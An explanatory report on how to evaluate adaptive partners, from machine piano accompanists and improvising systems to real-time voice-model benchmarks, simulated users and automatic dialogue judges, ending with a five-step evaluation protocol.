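Lagged cross-correlation is one of three main ways evaluators can estimate influence from a recording. It extends the comparison of current and previous beat lengths to loudness and movement. If the accompanist's playing best matches what the pianist did half a second earlier, the pianist may be leading. The method is less reliable with repetitive music. If both parts swell and fade every four seconds, accompaniment that matches what the pianist did half a second earlier also matches what the pianist does three and a half seconds later.

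Granger causality asks whether one player's past helps to predict the other player. The evaluator first predicts the accompanist's playing from the accompanist's own past, then adds the pianist's past and checks how much the prediction improves. A common measure is

influence = ln(error variance without the pianist / error variance with the pianist).

If adding the pianist to a prediction of the accompanist reduces the error variance from 100 to 80, the pianist's influence is 0.22. If adding the accompanist to a prediction of the pianist reduces it only from 100 to 98, the accompanist's influence is 0.02. The accompanist would then appear to be following the pianist.

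The third method is to fit the correction gains of the phase correction model. Suppose the pianist's next beat lasts 510 milliseconds when the pianist has just played 40 milliseconds ahead of the accompanist, 500 when they played exactly together, and 490 when the pianist was 40 milliseconds behind. The pianist is correcting a quarter of each gap, so the gain is 0.25. A designer can act on this number directly by changing the machine's own gain. Unlike the other two methods, this one doesn't work on loudness or body movement.

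All three methods can mistake the earlier player for the leader. Suppose a drummer keeps varying the tempo, and the pianist copies each change one beat after the drummer while the accompanist copies it two beats after the drummer. The accompanist then repeats the pianist's tempo changes one beat later. Both cross-correlation and Granger causality will identify the pianist as the leader, even if the accompanist has no input from the piano. Adding the drummer to the model fixes this, but evaluators can add only the causes they have recorded. *Directed causal effect with PCMCI in hyperscanning EEG time series* (Silfwerbrand, Koike and colleagues, 2024) lists the absence of unmeasured causes among the assumptions behind its more elaborate method.

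Playing first is even weaker evidence of leading, because good followers predict the leader's timing. Silfwerbrand and colleagues had three pairs of people take turns leading each other in tapped rhythms, and found an average difference of 6.5 milliseconds between leader and follower, with a standard deviation of 21. If the followers were late on average and those figures describe individual taps, the followers still tapped before the leader about 38 percent of the time.

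Dumas and Fairhurst note that correlation and Granger causality require a signal's mean and variance to stay stable. The perturbation test can violate that requirement by abruptly changing the key or tempo, so the evaluator should estimate influence separately before and after the change. Transfer entropy, a related measure of information flow, does not have this requirement but takes a lot of computation.

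With a machine partner, the evaluator can do better by having the accompanist play one note in eight 20 milliseconds late, chosen at random, and measuring the pianist's next beat. A pianist with a gain of 0.25 will lengthen that beat by 5 milliseconds on average. If the pianist's beats normally vary by 20 milliseconds, one late note isn't enough to detect this, but averaging over 100 reduces the standard error to 2 milliseconds. At two beats a second, 100 late notes take less than seven minutes. Because the late notes are random, a drummer or a marking in the score couldn't have caused the pattern. Just asking the pianist whether the partner was responding isn't enough, since amateur violinists could barely tell a live partner from a recording.

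### Testing the measures on human musicians

Klein and colleagues tested two of these methods in a case where they knew the direction of influence. Nine professional violinists played along with recordings of solo violin, repeating each piece eight times in a row. A recording can't respond, so any influence had to run from the recording to the violinist. The team compared the loudness of the two parts in steps of an eighth of a second, and Granger causality was larger in the correct direction for both pieces. In 98.5 percent of cases, the two parts also matched best with the recording ahead of the violinist or exactly level.

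As the violinists learned the recordings, the measured influence fell and synchrony rose, presumably because they remembered what came next and relied less on what they had just heard. Granger causality is zero between two identical signals, so a low value can mean that partners are ignoring each other or that they know exactly what the other will do. Measuring how closely the two parts match at the same moment helps distinguish these cases.

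Chang, Livingstone and colleagues went further in *Body sway reflects leadership in joint music performance* (2017) by assigning the leader. According to Medical Xpress' *String quartets become guinea pigs for a social interaction study* (2017), two professional quartets each played 12 pieces without rehearsal. Each player received a confidential sheet with instructions to lead or follow. There was always one leader and three followers, and the followers didn't know who was leading. The team recorded how the players' bodies swayed forwards and backwards, then calculated Granger causality between the players' movements.

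Assigned leaders influenced the other musicians more than followers did, and the other musicians influenced them less. Because the experimenters chose the leaders, this result is much stronger evidence than a correlation from an ordinary concert, where the musician with the melody might both lead and move more. It is also good evidence that the measure can detect an unannounced change of leader.

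The leaders had more influence than the other players even when the players couldn't see each other, so sway was probably not the main signal. Medical Xpress does describe it as a form of nonverbal communication. Klein and colleagues suggest that sway reflects how musicians plan their next sounds, and that the sounds carried the information. The effect was stronger when the players could see each other, so sight evidently helped too.

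These results seem to conflict with those from Goebl and Palmer's piano duets, in which assigned roles made almost no difference to how closely each player tracked the other's beats. Body sway may reflect how players shape whole phrases, while beat lengths mostly reflect small corrections. An evaluator who measures only one could fail to detect a leader.

More influence is not always better. Chang and colleagues found that players rated their performances more highly when their sway was more strongly coupled. But in *Creating a shared musical interpretation* (Wood, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a quartet played two unfamiliar pieces eight times each, and the players' influence on one another fell as they learned the pieces, while their ratings of their own performances rose until the fifth or sixth attempt. In *Leadership in Orchestra Emerges from the Causal Relationships of Movement Kinematics*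 (D'Ausilio, Badino and colleagues, 2012), experts preferred orchestral performances in which the conductor had more influence and the musicians coordinated less with one another. So an evaluator should compare the measured influence with the roles the partners intended, and not reward a system for having more of it.

### Effort, control and the feeling of playing together

A person may have to work hard to get a good joint result, like the pianist who spent whole performances pulling the ACCompanion program along. Some of that work is easy to count, such as how often a programmer undoes edits and repeats instructions, or how often a pianist restarts phrases and leaves out notes that confuse the program. The evaluator can also measure part of the person's control by asking the pianist to make the accompanist play more softly, change key and stop, then recording how often each request works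 and how long it takes. A rating of felt control, like the one the twelve musicians gave in Wu's experiment, measures something different, because people can feel in control of a system that barely responds to them.

*If Turing played piano with an artificial partner* (Dotov, Camarena and colleagues, 2024) shows why one question about the experience is not enough. Twenty people with piano experience took turns improvising short melodies with another person or with MusicVAE, a neural network from Magenta. Each turn lasted eight seconds and each trial 112 seconds. The network had eight settings, which differed in the length of the melodies it had learned from (two or four bars), how closely it imitated the person and how much its answers varied.

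After each trial, participants rated realism and enjoyment on seven-point scales. They also showed how closely they felt joined with their partner by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles, which ranged from separate (0) to almost completely overlapping (6). The table gives the model's estimates for the human partner and six of the settings.

| Partner | Realism | Enjoyment | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
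| Human | 4.1 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Two bars, close imitation, little variation | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Two bars, close imitation, more variation | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Two bars, loose imitation, little variation | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Two bars, loose imitation, more variation | 2.1 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Four bars, close imitation, little variation | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Four bars, close imitation, more variation | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

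Close imitation made a two-bar partner feel almost as connected as a human one, though people still enjoyed playing with it less. A developer who asked only about connection would conclude that the program was nearly finished. The difference in connection between the program and the human partner wasn't significant, but with 20 participants, that doesn't show the two were equal.

The simplest version did best here, although listeners in an earlier blind test had rated a much larger version's music as close to human. The team had to drop the larger version during pilot trials because its 16-bar answers interrupted the exchange. Music that scores well with listeners can evidently work poorly in a duet.

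A trial of less than two minutes may also make a partner that copies look better than it is. MusicVAE kept no information from one turn to the next, so it couldn't return to an idea from a minute earlier. Participants noticed that it matched their melodies but couldn't continue or complete their ideas. This limitation would probably matter far more in a 20-minute session than it did in seven short exchanges.

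### How partners change over repeated sessions

Odessa's designers expected that pure imitation would not hold a musician's interest for long. The program has three layers of behaviour. One plays on its own, one adapts to the pitch, loudness and timing of the human's playing, and one diverges by ignoring the human, falling silent or starting an ending. If the program adapts for too long, a timer makes it diverge.

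The experts still complained that the system sometimes followed too closely, and one called this "shadowing". Another wanted it to respond when a musician had taken up a musical idea it had played: "it should respond to the fact that I was responding to it". Over the three duets, nothing changed for one of the eight players, and the performances got gradually worse for another.

The interviews give a fuller picture of what went wrong than a rating would, but Adam Linson, who designed Odessa, conducted them himself, so players may have softened their criticism. He tried to prevent this by having them talk freely before he said anything about the system and by asking questions that made criticism easy.

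Linson and colleagues then gave Odessa a short memory. Each note it heard stayed active for up to ten seconds, and it chose its own notes at random from those still active. Two of the original players tried this version and found it playful and more sensitive to context. But they also criticised its lack of emotion, which nobody had mentioned before. The team suspects that a more adaptive partner had raised their expectations. If so, a better system can get worse reviews, and evaluators should be careful when comparing ratings from different years. The memory may not explain all of the improvement, because the team had also replaced the synthesised piano with a real one and the players had read about the first study.

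Changes in a partnership are harder to explain when the system learns too. In *Adaptation and Perceived Creative Autonomy in Gesture-Controlled Interactive Music*, Smith and Freeman (2025) tested GestAlt with five musicians. The system tracks a performer's hands through a camera, learns to turn their movements into changes in sound, and displays its decisions. Over several sessions, the musicians' view of GestAlt as an autonomous creative partner changed as they learned to perform with it. Their backgrounds affected how they wanted it to behave, and its ability to adapt affected how much autonomy they expected. The interviews can describe this change, but they can't separate the effect of the musicians' learning from that of the system's.

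An evaluator can divide it by swapping partners. Suppose some musicians have practised with a system for three sessions and others are new to it, and both groups play with an adapted and an unadapted copy. The joint scores, again invented, are:

| | Unadapted copy | Adapted copy |
|---|---|---|
| New musician | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Returning musician | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Of the total gain of 0.20, the musician's learning accounts for 0.10 and the system's for 0.02. The remaining 0.08 appears only when a musician plays with a copy of the system that has adapted to them. A company that reported the full 0.20 as the benefit of its learning algorithm would greatly overstate that benefit.

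### What current benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks for voice models mostly test much shorter stretches of interaction. FD-bench is one of the few designed to measure how a model handles conversation in real time. Its first version measures how long the model takes to begin its turn. Version 1.5 tests whether it responds properly when the user interrupts, makes a listening noise such as "uh-huh" or talks to someone else, and when there is speech in the background. Version 3 adds tasks that require tools. Thinking Machines Lab published these scores in May 2026, two months before OpenAI released GPT-Live:

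| Model | Delay, version 1 (seconds) | Average, version 1.5 | Response quality, version 3 | Tasks passed at first attempt, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's interaction model | 0.40 | 77.8 | 82.8% | 68% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | 1.18 | 46.8 | 80.0% | 52% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, most reasoning | 1.63 | 47.8 | 81.0% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 | 54.3 | 68.5% | 48% |
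| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 0.94 | 45.5 | 71.4% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 2.14 | 39.0 | 60.0% | 50% |

The interaction model has a large advantage in the version 1.5 results. The version 3 results are harder to interpret because the lab ran that test with its slower background model switched on. Goedecke, a commentator on the release, argues that adding a strong reasoning model was an easy way to raise such scores. He also says the lab barely beat GPT-Realtime-2. Its lead is narrow on response quality, but it is ten points on tasks passed.

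The main omission is a live speaker who can react to the model. Version 1.5 plays prerecorded audio, so a model that cuts in half a second too early loses credit for that moment, but the recording continues unchanged. A real speaker might give shorter answers for the rest of the call.

Thinking Machines Lab built two tests for speech that the user has requested in advance. In TimeSpeak, the model has to speak at set times, for example reminding someone to breathe every four seconds. In CueSpeak, it has to respond to a cue, for example supplying the right word whenever the user slips into another language, and it must talk over the user to get full marks. A language model grades the responses and gives credit only if the content is right and the timing falls within a permitted window, so a correct reminder just outside the window scores no better than silence. Neither test measures whether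 the user still wants the interruptions after ten minutes or can keep talking through them.

The lab also adapted three video tests, in which a model has to count repetitions of an exercise, answer a question as soon as the answer appears, or say when an action starts and stops. It reports that no other existing model could meaningfully do these tasks, and that the others stayed silent or answered wrongly. On the question-answering test, a model that never speaks scores 25 out of 100, so a low score may not reflect any ability.

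Longer tests again include a person. In Collaborative Gym, a framework that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, an agent and a person plan a trip, analyse data or write a survey of related research, and either can act without waiting for a turn. Real users preferred the collaborative agents' work to that of fully autonomous agents in 86 percent of comparisons for travel plans, 74 percent for data analysis and 66 percent for research surveys. Those figures exclude sessions that failed to deliver a result. The tasks also don't require close timing, so a good score is weak evidence that an agent could accompany a pianist or hold a conversation.

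### Simulated and real users

Simulated users make long tests practical. A simulated pianist can change key in the same bar a thousand times without getting tired or remembering the last attempt, so simulation is good for finding faults. It is much less reliable for estimating benefits. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, the role-playing simulator showed a large improvement that people didn't notice.

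A simulator should therefore first rank systems in the same order as people do. Four systems make six pairs, and a simulator that agrees with people on three of them does no better than chance. The simulated partner in the chord-accompaniment experiments failed this check.

Artificial conversations can also make an automatic judge look better than it is. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, trained a model to judge whether a spoken dialogue is acceptable in both content and timing. Its list of faults includes interrupting during a pause, ignoring an interruption, forgetting the topic after one, and "overly deferential ceding", in which a system stops talking because the user said "uh-huh". Few other benchmarks count too much deference as an error.

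On artificial dialogues like those in its training data, the judge matched the correct labels 98.5 percent of the time. On real conversations between people and machines, it matched human experts 77 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for GPT-4o and 61 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 44 dialogues. If so, the judge matched the experts on just four more dialogues than GPT-4o did.

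A judge with that accuracy can still compare systems, but it understates the differences between them. Suppose one system handles 80 percent of dialogues well and another handles 70 percent. If the judge misjudges 23 percent of the good dialogues and 23 percent of the bad ones, the measured rates will be about 66 and 61 percent, so a gap of ten points shrinks to about five. Evaluators should have people label a sample of their own sessions to find out how often the judge is wrong.

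### A minimum protocol

A small team could cover the main risks in five steps:

1. Record the person working alone, then with a partner that can't adapt, such as a recording or an assistant that only answers requests.
2. Run one session without a planned change and one with an abrupt change that only the person knows about. Score the result in equal blocks and record what each partner does separately.
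3. Vary the system's timing or suggestions slightly at random, and measure whether the person follows.
4. After each block, ask about effort and control. Count corrections and time the system's response to a few fixed requests, including a request to stop.
5. Repeat the test on at least three days. On the last day, include an unadapted copy of the system, then have the person work alone again.

The number of people an evaluation needs depends on how much the difference between the systems varies from person to person. If one system scores 0.1 higher than another on average, and that difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across people, the evaluator needs about 32 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Odessa's first study had eight people and GestAlt's had five, which is enough to discover what annoys musicians but not to rank two similar systems.

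Each measure catches a fault that the others can miss:

| Measure | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| Joint result compared with working alone | a pleasant partner that contributes nothing |
| Comparison with a partner that can't adapt | a system whose adaptation makes no difference |
| Number of blocks needed to recover | a partner that works well only until something changes |
| Separate record of who changed | a recovery that happened because the person gave up |
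| Person's response to random variations | an accompanist that leads without its designer intending it |
| Corrections and ratings of effort | a good result that the person had to rescue |
| Response to fixed requests | a system that feels controllable but doesn't obey |
| Unadapted copy on the last day | a learning system that takes credit for the person's progress |
| Working alone again at the end | a person who has become dependent on the system |
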